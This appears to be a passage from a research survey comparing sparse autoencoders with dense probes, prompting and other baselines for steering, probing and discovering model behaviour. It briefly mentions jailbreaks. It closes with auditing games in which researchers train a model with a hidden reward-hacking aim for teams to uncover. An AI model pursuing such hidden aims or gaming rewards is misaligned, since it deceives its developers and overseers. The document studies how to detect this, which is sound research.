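*CLaS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to treating both sides equally. The task is to make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. There are 70 questions in each of 32 languages, so every target language gets 2,240 tests. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the answers' relevance and the share of answers in the right language.

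In the test mentioned earlier on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, both sides used difference in means on 10 million tokens per language. The version with raw activations scored 84.5, and the version with SAE latents scored 42.3. Wrong descriptions can't explain the gap, because neither side used any.

It is less obvious what the SAE version tests. The decoder is linear, so decoding the difference between two average codes gives the difference between the average reconstructions. Each activation is the sum of its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $e$, which gives

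$$\text{mean}(\hat{x}^+) - \text{mean}(\hat{x}^-) = \left[\text{mean}(x^+) - \text{mean}(x^-)\right] - \left[\text{mean}(e^+) - \text{mean}(e^-)\right]$$

At the same layer, the SAE's direction would therefore be the ordinary difference in means, minus whatever the SAE systematically fails to reconstruct. In the toy SAE from the first section, subtracting the activation on "The" from the activation on "closes" gives (2.4, 0.6), and subtracting their reconstructions gives (2.4, 0.8). This calculation uses every latent, so it doesn't test the main promise of SAE steering, that a few well-chosen latents can produce a specific effect.

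The raw version used layer 20 and the SAE version used layer 25. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that public SAEs existed for only five layers of the model, but layer 20 was one of them, so both versions could have used it.

Even the steering strength isn't really the same, though it was 5 on both sides. The raw version moves the activation by exactly 5. The SAE version changes the code by 5, and how far that moves the activation depends on how the latents' directions combine. With the toy SAE, the code for "closes" minus the code for "The" is (1.5, 0.8, −0.9, 0), which has length 1.92. It decodes to (2.4, 0.8), which has length 2.53, so a strength of 5 in the code would move the activation by about 6.6.

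The scores also vary too much between languages to rely on the average. The SAE version scored 85.4 for Chinese, fairly close to the raw version's 97.6, but only 11.3 for Vietnamese, where the raw version scored 96.9. Poor reconstruction of some languages might explain part of this variation, but Lamsiyah and colleagues say they can't separate its effect from other causes with these results.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

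Prompting's lead in AxBench doesn't come from extra supervision or tuning in the benchmark. It received only the concept's name, while difference in means received 144 examples. A language model wrote its single prompt, with no search over strengths. The case against including prompting is that developers trained these models to follow instructions.

Prompting's lead depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73 at the two layers, about the same as LoReFT. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, it scored about 1.07, while LoReFT reached at most 0.78. If larger models generally follow instructions better, SAE steering may look worse against prompting on them even when the SAEs are just as good.

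Prompting can also score well below difference in means, as in *CLaS-Bench*, where it scored 67.7 with instructions in English and 67.3 with instructions in the target language. These were simple prompts, though, such as "Respond in German" after the question. They almost completely failed when the target was English, scoring 7.1, which suggests that a better prompt would have helped. Prompting scored far higher than difference in means for some languages with less text available, such as Georgian (80.3 against 32.9) and Maltese (68.7 against 15.6). Using the better of the English prompt and difference in means for each language would give an average of about 90.

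Prompting is therefore a fair baseline for practitioners. Jørgensen and Hansen consider steering with latents less useful in production because they see it as "controlled damage" to the model. But AxBench measures only how well a method adds a concept to answers for cooperative users. Wu and colleagues cite jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, as one reason to seek alternatives to prompting and fine-tuning. A method that scored lower than prompting could still be useful if it were harder for users to undo, but neither benchmark tests how easily users can undo a method's effects.

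### An experiment that would separate the causes

Each of these comparisons changes several things at once. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary them separately. Researchers would combine each of several SAE dictionaries with the same set of rules for choosing latents, some using labels and some not, and with two kinds of controller, one that always steers and one that steers only when some condition holds. Dense probes and directions from raw activations would serve as baselines, with the same labels, tuning budget and data split. Researchers would compare how much of the target behaviour each method achieves for a given loss of other abilities, so the results wouldn't depend on a single steering strength.

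Sorting AxBench's steering scores by what each method knows shows which comparison is missing:

| Information about the concept | Direction from an SAE | Direction from raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Name or description only | Latent chosen by description: 0.165 | None |
| Labels, used to recognise the concept | Latent with the best AUC: 0.157 | Difference in means: 0.239; linear probe: 0.098 |
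| Labels, used to change the output | None | ReFT-r1: 0.543 |

ReFT-r1 was trained on the labels to make the model produce the concept, but no SAE method in AxBench used the labels for this. To make the comparison more even, one could use the same 144 examples to find the latent that most increases the probability of the positive responses. With the gradient that Guo and colleagues recommend, this search would take little compute. If the chosen latents then scored close to 0.543 on the same 500 concepts, most of ReFT-r1's lead would have come from how it used the labels. If they stayed near 0.165, the more likely explanation would be that single latents don't provide the directions needed for steering. Either way, a concept without a suitable latent would have to count as a failure, because ReFT-r1's score includes the concepts it steers poorly.

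## Could a perfect sparse autoencoder still lose these tests?

Some defenders of SAEs argue that even a flawless SAE could lose to a dense probe. If so, a loss is weak evidence about the SAE's quality, even when researchers carefully match labels, layers and tuning. Simple algebra shows when a flawless SAE can lose.

### Where a dense probe's score comes from

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. Since $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the latents' directions $d_i$, weighted by their activations $z_i$, plus $b_{\text{dec}}$, a dense probe's score before it becomes a probability is

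$$w \cdot x + b = \underbrace{\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i}_{\text{weighted sum of latents}} + \underbrace{w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w \cdot e}_{\text{error}}$$

The weighted sum and the constant form an SAE probe in which latent $i$ has weight $w \cdot d_i$. If the SAE is lossless, $e$ is zero, and this probe scores every text exactly as the dense probe does.

The toy SAE from the first section isn't lossless. With the difference-in-means direction $w$ = (1.4, 0.4) and $b$ = 0, the weights are 1.4 for A, 0.4 for B, −1.4 for C and −0.4 for D.

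| Token | Dense score | All latents | Error | Latent A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.18 | −1.26 | 0.08 | 0 |
| bar | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0 |
| closes | 2.42 | 2.42 | 0 | 2.10 |

A probe on all four latents ranks the tokens in the same order as the dense probe, despite the error. A probe on A alone can't distinguish "The" from "bar", whose scores differ by 2.4 under the dense probe. In this example, the limit on k hurts the probe's performance more than the loss of information does.

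An SAE's overall reconstruction error is a poor measure of this damage, because only the error along $w$ affects the probe. An SAE could reconstruct 99% of the variance in the activations and still miss the direction that a particular probe uses.

A lossless SAE also needn't have sensible latents. Without its threshold, the toy SAE would rebuild every activation exactly, and so would an SAE whose four directions were rotated by 45 degrees. At most one of the two SAEs could have a latent that stands for drinking places. A perfect SAE would need both zero error and a separate latent for each of the model's concepts. Of these two requirements, only zero error guarantees that a probe on all the latents can match a linear dense probe.

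The SAE probe can even do better than a dense probe, because the threshold makes latents nonlinear. In the toy SAE, adding A and C gives the size of the activation's first number, whether positive or negative, as long as that size is above 0.5. No linear probe on the activation can compute this. It is a counterexample to the argument, made by a commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues, that an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions available to a dense probe because latents are "basically linear".

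### Lost information or too few latents?

The probes that Smith and colleagues trained on reconstructions help to separate the two kinds of loss. Such a probe can draw on every latent, so no limit on k affects it, but it has no access to the error. The table shows how much AUC these probes lost compared with probes on the raw activation:

| SAE | Training prompts | Ordinary test prompts | OOD prompts |
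|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dense probe scored about 0.999 on the OOD prompts, which puts the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction at about 0.951. The reconstruction probe ranked roughly one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. A limit on k can't explain that loss, and fine-tuning removed only about a fifth of it.

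Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the SAEs discard relevant information, but the probe's training data could also explain it. Both probes were almost perfect on the training prompts, so many different directions must have fitted those prompts well. Training on the reconstructions may have produced a direction that happened to fail on the OOD prompts, even though a better one was available. One could check this by training a probe on the reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the rest. A nearly perfect score would mean that the information had survived and that the original training data hadn't been enough for the probe to find it.

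Other work suggests that SAEs do leave out directions they could have represented. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well and had less interpretable latents than SAEs trained on the linear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to Gemma-2-9B and finds more linear structure in the errors of Gemma Scope SAEs than in those of SAEs trained specifically for clinical text. A general-purpose SAE may have too few latents to represent the finer distinctions of a specialised subject. Neither result shows that the missing directions include one for harmful intent.

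### The ideal SAE

Besides objecting to the use of a single layer, Till made a broader argument in his comment on the post by Subhash and Josh. He imagined an SAE that had found every feature the model represents at a layer, each in its most basic form. Its directions would be perfectly aligned, its features would have clear meanings, and it would have no reconstruction error. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its outputs, but Till doubted that it would do well on the 113 datasets, even with a better choice of layer.

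One reason a perfect sparse autoencoder could still lose is that the model may not represent the target linearly at any layer. Till tentatively gives the example of whether the second half of a prompt follows logically from the first.

A nonlinear baseline could still win on such a target. Suppose a text counts as positive if exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A perfect SAE has a latent for each feature, but every weighted sum of the two has an AUC of 0.5. If both weights are positive, for example, the negative texts get both the highest scores (when they have both features) and the lowest (when they have neither). A small neural network could learn the rule from either the raw activation or the two latents, so the SAE would lose only because the classifier using its latents was too simple.

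This probably explains few of the actual losses, because the best baseline was also most often logistic regression. When the winning baseline is linear, a lossless SAE can lose only because of the limit on k or because training produces worse weights.

Till's other reason is that a target may combine many basic features, so a probe limited to 16 latents would miss most of it even if every latent were perfect. The scores would look just like those of the concept split among 40 latents in the section on choosing k, so we can't tell from probing scores alone whether the SAE has divided one concept into fragments or the human label combines many genuine concepts.

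Till concluded that the results should hardly change anyone's view of SAEs as a way to find unknown features, but should matter to anyone planning to use them for probing with scarce data. The reply in the thread largely accepted this, adding that SAEs may well capture the model's own concepts "and not the things we want", but that this would make them substantially less useful for practical tasks. Both points can be true, because an SAE that perfectly captured the model's concepts would still be of little use to a practitioner who needs to detect logical entailment if entailment weren't among them.

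### What does a loss count against?

Marks and Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, had a similar disagreement. Nanda distinguished three hopes for SAEs: that they would find unexpected concepts, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He still considered the first promising. He thought the harmful-intent experiment tested the other two, because a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better.

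Marks replied that sparse probing instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts from a reasonable set. This hypothesis might be false even for a perfect SAE. He thought it had been worth testing but found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also thought its failure counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. He doesn't regard a dense probe as an interpretability method if researchers use it only as a classifier and never interpret its direction. On this view, if such a probe wins, the task didn't need interpretability.

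Nanda answered that his lower opinion of SAEs came from many results, including other failed applications and known faults such as absorption. But he also defended the experiment. He would have been happy with a score slightly below the dense probe's, but he thought a large gap on an important concept implied that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

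That last sentence is a partial concession to Marks. If harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts, lacking a latent for it isn't a flaw in the SAE. How strongly a loss counts against the SAE depends on how often a good SAE would lose too. Suppose a poor SAE loses such a comparison 95% of the time. A loss then multiplies the odds that the SAE is poor by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, if a good SAE loses 80% of the time, and by 4.75 if a good one loses only 20% of the time. Marks's argument supports something like 1.2, and Nanda's expectation of a close score supports something like 4.75.

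Marks's argument doesn't extend to the probes on reconstructions, though. These probes don't assume that a few concepts are enough, and if the SAE's decomposition were complete, they would receive the same input as the dense probe. The OOD loss of 0.048 is therefore better evidence about the SAE than the scores of the few-latent probes, though it doesn't show whether the information is missing or just harder for training to find.

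Marks later explained that he objected only to experiments that use the SAE to restrict a probe to a few latents. He considers it a fair test if people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had done this to remove gender cues from a classifier of professions, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, because someone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

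### Four explanations of the harmful-intent result

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn: noise that exists only in the training examples, spurious cues that work until the kind of prompt changes, and the true signal. With about 4,000 training examples, noise was not a problem for either probe. The SAE probes must therefore have relied more on spurious cues, or captured less of the true signal. The team offer four explanations, and each one leads to a different prediction:

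| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent combines many basic concepts | Raise k far above 50 | The OOD score keeps rising |
| The SAE has learned the basic concepts badly | Use an SAE with cleaner latents at the same k | Few-latent probes improve, even if reconstruction doesn't |
| The dictionary lacks some of the directions | Train probes on OOD prompts, using raw activations and reconstructions | The probe on reconstructions still does worse |
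| Spurious cues have latents just as good as those for the true signal | Choose and weight the latents using OOD prompts, at the same k | Few-latent probes catch up |

The OOD prompts used for training in the last two experiments would have to be separate from those used for testing.

If harmful intent combines many concepts, even a perfect SAE would fail at a small k, and the team would consider that a fundamental problem with the method. But some single latents in the fine-tuned SAEs came close to a dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts, which would be hard to achieve if the concept needed dozens of latents. The team also considers that the concept may be fuzzy and depend on the labeler's values. However, a dense probe trained on one collection of prompts was almost perfect on others, which would be surprising if the labels were so subjective.

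Better training could help with both badly learned concepts and missing directions. Fine-tuning improved the single latents significantly, which suggests the original SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly. The loss in reconstruction is consistent with missing directions. Pruning should have helped if the problem was spurious cues, but the team had already used the SAE to remove such cues from the data for both sides. The team suspects a mixture of causes.

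### Tests where the true concepts are known

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by building artificial activations from known features. *SynthSAEBench* forms each activation, a list of 768 numbers, by adding up features drawn from a set of 16,384, each with its own direction. An average activation contains about 34 features. Some features can occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Every target is a single linear feature, so neither of Till's reasons applies.

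Even so, the SAEs had clearly lower F1 scores than the heavily tuned dense probes. Part of this gap arises because only the probes used labels. Each latent was scored on how well its activity matched the feature closest to its direction, and any activation above zero counted as a detection.

The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, too few for one per feature. The benchmark's creators consider this realistic, since the SAEs used on language models are presumably too narrow as well. They attribute the imperfect scores partly to the training loss, which rewards a narrow SAE for mixing several features in one latent. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores, so an SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately without matching the true features any better.

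In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same synthetic data and gave labels to the SAE side. He trained 35 SAEs and tested probes on up to 16 latents. When the target was one of the 4,096 most common features, almost every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 with 16 latents. Yet the average similarity between the latents' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe trained with labels on 16 latents can therefore detect a single feature almost perfectly, even when the SAE's directions are rather inaccurate.

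But the labels might not have closed the whole gap in *SynthSAEBench*, because Chanin's test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose a probe gets 99% of each class right, but the feature is present in only one activation in 200. Among 20,000 activations, the probe would find 99 of the 100 positives and wrongly flag 199 negatives, for an F1 score of about 0.50. Chanin also compared the SAEs only with each other, not with dense probes.

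Chanin's results show that probing can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, at least when all the features are linear and the task is hard enough. For targets that combine two or three features, such as "both of these or that one", the rank correlation between accuracy with 16 latents and the quality of the directions was 0.87. For single features it was 0.49, partly because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. But probing can't detect wrong decoder directions, because a probe uses only the latents' activations. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, its probing accuracy stayed at 0.881.

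Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the 4,096 most common features, with exactly the right directions and activations. It lost one of SAEBench's tests, in which researchers switch off latents to remove a misleading cue such as gender. With ten latents switched off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for a simple cue, so switching off ten also removes nine other concepts. With 500 switched off, better SAEs tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64). This makes the large advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench's disentanglement tests less convincing.

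There is also evidence that a perfect dictionary could beat a dense probe at detection. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), only one is present at a time, and the first two can have a strength of 1 or 2. The third concept, at strength 1, gives the activation (0.8, 0.6), which lies inside the quadrilateral with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). No straight line separates it from those four points, so a linear probe can't reliably detect the third concept. Knowing the three directions and that only one concept is present is enough to identify it, and a TopK SAE with these directions and K = 1 would get all five cases right.

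The advantage could be large in principle. If there are a million concepts and 100 are present at a time, the theory behind the paper suggests that nonlinear methods need roughly 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while linear methods need roughly 20,000. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, which falls between these figures, though both ignore constant factors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether methods could detect concepts in new combinations. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. Both linear probes and SAEs failed. A method that knew the true directions and searched for the best sparse code separately for each activation recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The same search using an SAE's learned directions didn't match that result, so the researchers blame those directions more than the SAE's one-step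 encoder.

On real activations, searching for each code separately, with a dictionary learned without labels, beat probing the raw activations on Pythia-70M, a very small model. It also beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets tried on Gemma-2-2B. This somewhat supports the view that better dictionaries would make better probes. But the linear probes in the synthetic experiments failed when the combinations changed, whereas the dense probe for harmful intent stayed almost perfect on new kinds of prompts, so even a perfect SAE could hardly beat it on a task like that.

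## How do sparse autoencoders compare with baselines when the task is discovery?

Training a dense probe requires labeled examples, so researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of. An SAE needs no labels, and one of its thousands of latents may reveal something the researcher would never have looked for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the real advantage of SAEs is in discovery, and that the well-known negative results come from a different kind of task.

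### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In a detection task such as "Does this text mention dogs?", someone specifies the concept before any method runs. The same is true of steering and of unlearning, which aims to make a model lose a particular area of knowledge. In a discovery task, the method has to find the concept. For example, a newspaper with thousands of headlines and their click counts might want to know what attracts readers. The answer could be as familiar as "expresses surprise", but Peng and colleagues still call it unknown because nobody could have named it as the answer beforehand.

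In all the large probing and steering studies where SAEs lost to baselines, the researchers specified the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues count among the successes a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which used close relatives of SAEs to examine how a language model produces its answers. When the model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. This suggests that the model chooses a rhyme before it starts the line, and intervention experiments supported that interpretation. The researchers didn't have to suspect a rabbit in advance, but they did need a precise latent, because one that responded to every animal would have been little evidence about the rhyme.

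An unreliable latent also does less harm in discovery than in detection. A detector built on a latent inherits all of its mistakes, but in discovery researchers only need to get an idea from the latent. They can then test the idea without the latent, by having a language model label the headlines for surprise and comparing the labels with the clicks.

This check exposes false leads but not missed discoveries. The latent for places in Italy, for example, had a description that mentioned names of researchers. If headlines about Italy attracted readers, that latent would predict clicks, but someone relying on its description would test headlines that name researchers, find no effect and drop the idea. A concept without any latent would be even harder to notice.

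The distinction between inputs and outputs fits the published results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are better at discovery than other methods. Lindsey's couplet finding is striking, but Peng and colleagues don't mention any other method that failed to produce it. Their other main example of success, a method for generating hypotheses, comes from an earlier paper by the same five researchers. They also concede that SAEs may still turn out to work well on known concepts, and that people who care mostly about steering needn't be persuaded by their argument.

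### What would make a discovery test fair?

Dense probes and steering prompts are the wrong baselines for a discovery task. Better ones include reading a sample of the texts, sorting them into clusters, fitting a topic model (which groups words that tend to occur together), and asking a language model to describe patterns in them. A fair test compares sparse autoencoders with methods like these, using each to search the texts.

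A discovery task may supply labels for an outcome, such as clicks, but not for the concept that explains the outcome. A subtler problem is that a researcher who has just used an SAE to find a fault knows what to look for when trying the baseline.

Both methods also need the same budget of time, queries and guesses. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right, a method with one guess succeeds 10% of the time and a method with ten guesses succeeds 65% of the time.

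Scoring is easiest when the researchers have planted the answer themselves, though planted answers may be easier to find than natural ones. Otherwise they have to check each finding on fresh data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this for findings of the form "model A does X more than model B". A language model acts as judge. It reads both models' responses to the same prompt and decides whether X applies more to A, more to B or to neither. Over $n$ prompts, the frequency $f$ and the accuracy $a$ are

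$$f = \frac{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $n_{\text{right}}$ counts the prompts on which X applies more to the model named in the finding, and $n_{\text{wrong}}$ those on which it applies more to the other.

Earlier work often reported only a difference in frequency, which in these terms is

$$\frac{n_{\text{right}} - n_{\text{wrong}}}{n} = f(2a - 1)$$

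A behaviour that appears on 5% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.05. A behaviour that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, gets the same score. Anyone worried about rare but dangerous behaviour would want to distinguish between the two.

None of these measures counts the differences that a method failed to find. Only a test with known answers can do that.

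### Finding faults in datasets

Some of the most direct evidence comes from mistakes that researchers found in data they were using for something else. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammaticality, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical text, with a test AUC of 0.76. When they read the sentences that activated this latent despite a "grammatical" label, many looked ungrammatical.

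This observation led to the vote among three language models, which disagreed with a quarter of the labels. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models' figure may be too high.

The same fault could be found without the SAE. A logistic regression probe on the raw activations also classified many of these sentences as ungrammatical, and reading the examples where its predictions differed from the labels revealed the fault.

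The second fault was in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, yet it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. That led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found that the last token often revealed whether ChatGPT or a person had written the text. To test whether a dense probe would also have led them to this fault, they ran one over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The tokens with the highest scores were also punctuation.

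The question-mark cue in the harmful-intent data has no such follow-up. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the cue if they had used only dense probes and hadn't read through the data. They guessed that examining a dense probe's strongest examples would have worked, as it had for Kantamneni and colleagues, but they didn't report trying it.

In both cases where researchers tried a baseline, they had used the SAE first and already knew what was wrong. The results therefore show that a dense probe can reveal these faults, but not that someone using one would have found them as quickly. Hindsight matters less for CoLA than for the final-token cue, because reading examples where a classifier disagrees with the labels is an obvious way to look for wrong labels. A blind test would give two groups of people the same faulty datasets, one group with an SAE and the other with a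 dense probe and a large body of text, and record how long each group took to find the faults.

Kantamneni and colleagues point to one advantage that an SAE should keep even then. A dense probe mixes all its cues in a single direction. The harmful-intent data originally contained two such cues: question marks and prompts that ended in brackets. Suppose a probe's score rises by 3 on a question mark and by 1 on a closing bracket. Nearly all its strongest examples would contain question marks, and the brackets could go unnoticed. Among SAE latents, the two cues could appear as separate entries in the same list. Someone with a dense probe could remove the question marks, retrain and look again, but this finds roughly one cue per round.

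Marks suggests that the baseline's success weakens the case for SAEs in particular more than the case for interpretability in general. People had to examine what the dense probe responded to, which is arguably interpretability too.

### Generating hypotheses about text

A more systematic test comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, the study behind much of the case for discovery. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from a set of texts with an outcome for each, such as headlines with engagement levels, and works like this:

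1. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, one list of 1,536 numbers for the whole text. The researchers train an SAE on these embeddings.
2. A regression with an L1 penalty predicts the outcome from the latents, and keeps only the useful ones.
3. A language model reads texts that activate each remaining latent and describes what they have in common. The description becomes a hypothesis about the outcome.

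The SAE therefore plays its part in step 1 only, and nobody has to choose a layer or a way of pooling tokens.

A latent can predict the outcome while its description doesn't, so the researchers derived a bound on how much the last step can lose. For an outcome $Y$ between 0 and 1, they measure how well a yes-or-no property $Z$ separates the texts by

$$S(Z) = \left| E[Y \mid Z = 1] - E[Y \mid Z = 0] \right|$$

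Let $Z$ say whether the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ whether the described concept is present. Then

$$\left| S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z) \right| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept.

Suppose the average outcome is 0.6 for headlines that activate a latent and 0.4 for the rest, so that $S(Z)$ is 0.2, and that the latent and the concept are each absent from 95% of headlines. If the description's precision and recall are both 0.95, using it in place of the latent reduces the separation by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which leaves at least 0.147. If both are 0.80, the possible loss is 0.21, which is more than $S(Z)$, so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation. The theory therefore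 supports the method only when the descriptions are accurate. Otherwise, the researchers have to rely on testing the hypotheses.

They ran that test on headlines, speeches in Congress and restaurant reviews. Of 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were statistically significant, while no baseline had more than 24. On synthetic datasets with known answers, the method beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1. Peng and colleagues also report that people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Some are unsurprising, such as that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy, but others are less obvious, such as that headlines get less engagement when they ask the reader a question directly. On two of the datasets, some hypotheses hadn't come up in earlier detailed analyses.

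The baselines were real attempts at discovery, including prompting language models, a topic model called BERTopic, and counting words and phrases. The language models were at a disadvantage because one prompt fits only a few examples, while the regression in step 2 uses the whole dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from the regression rather than the SAE.

Another baseline helps separate the two. It skips the SAE, selects among the embedding's own 1,536 numbers, and interprets those it selects. This also did worse, so the SAE seems to contribute something. But raw coordinates were a weak baseline in probing, where independent component analysis found much better directions without an SAE. Running steps 2 and 3 on independent components would be a harder test for HypotheSAEs.

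### What do language models do differently?

A company that releases a new version of a model may want to know how its behaviour has changed, without having to guess the changes in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to look for such differences in the models' responses. A single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the responses, and a public SAE at layer 50 gives the latents active in each one, so the models being compared don't need SAEs of their own.

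To find what was distinctive about xAI's Grok-4, they compared its responses to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other models. Each latent's score was the share of Grok-4's responses that activated it minus the highest share for any other model. They wrote new descriptions for the top 200 latents and had a language model condense these into at most ten hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often, and the verified difference was 20 points.

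In both baselines, a language model listed differences between pairs of responses, and the researchers then summarised or clustered the lists. The SAE's hypotheses had larger verified differences on average, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saved the most when many models were compared, because the researchers could reuse each model's codes, while the baselines had to process the responses again for every comparison.

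They also looked for unexpected correlations, such as French texts that all contain emojis. For a pair of latents $i$ and $j$, they computed

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

where each $p$ is the share of texts in which the latents are active. It is 1 if neither latent is ever active without the other and 0 if they are independent. They kept pairs with a high value but unrelated descriptions, so that "dog" and "pet" wouldn't count as a discovery. If ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and only these contain emojis, the value is 1. If another 90 texts contain emojis, it falls to 0.5.

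Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with artificial correlations, including Croatian with many emojis and baseball rules explained in slang, among 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the correlations. The researchers also gave a language model all the texts at once, in ten shuffled orders, and it found the correlations in some orders but missed them in others.

The test has known answers, but it allowed the two methods different numbers of guesses. The language model could name up to ten correlations, while the SAE succeeded if relevant pairs were among all those that passed the filter. The 61,521 described latents form almost 1.9 billion pairs before filtering, and a long enough list will contain the planted correlation along with many others. Jiang and colleagues partly address this concern by checking the pairs they found in 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the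 Pile. The latents in these pairs were generally more strongly correlated than the concepts that a language model or a topic model had proposed. But Jiang and colleagues say that a person still has to look through the candidates.

Kempf and colleagues then improved both the pipeline based on language models and the one based on an SAE. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from real conversations and tested the hypotheses on 500 others.

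| Models compared | Found by both methods | Only by the language-model method | Only by the SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers, factual errors | Finance-specific patterns, such as promoting rapid growth |
| Gemma-2-9B and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter, poorer answers | Factual errors | Odd patterns at the ends of texts |
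| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer one | – | An explicit mention of more mathematical notation |

The two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model method described behaviour at a more general level. For instance, it reported that the newer Gemini "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw those tables. On a five-point scale of abstraction, the language-model method scored 3.0 and the SAE method 1.33. The judge also usually accepted more of the language-model method's hypotheses than the SAE method's on the data that had produced them.

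Surprisingly, the SAE method missed the drop in the average length of Qwen's answers from 496 tokens to 68. This is probably because the method records whether latents are active in a text, and no particular latent has to represent brevity.

The harmful-advice finding shows why one combined score can mislead. It pointed to the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. It would rank below many trivial formatting changes if findings were sorted by difference in frequency.

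Kempf and colleagues' better baselines are one plausible reason why they didn't find the advantage for the SAE that Jiang and colleagues did. The studies also differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues scored hypotheses by difference in frequency and found the SAE most convincing when comparing one model with many, while Kempf and colleagues compared models only in pairs. Kempf and colleagues' five measures don't include cost, so the SAE may well still be cheaper.

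Neither method discovered that the altered Gemma assumed its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts could bring out the assumption, and that even then it rarely showed in the responses, so methods that use only the responses had almost no evidence of it. An SAE applied to the altered model's own activations might do better, and auditing experiments test this.

### Auditing games

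In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and challenge others to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose aim was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. Four human teams took part, and three discovered the aim.

At first, the game looked like a success for SAEs. Marks later listed it among the tasks where semantic search, a simpler method that looks for texts with a similar meaning instead of the same words, had turned out to be a good baseline. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had thought. He thinks this is little evidence against SAEs in particular, but that it means fewer tasks need any kind of interpretability.

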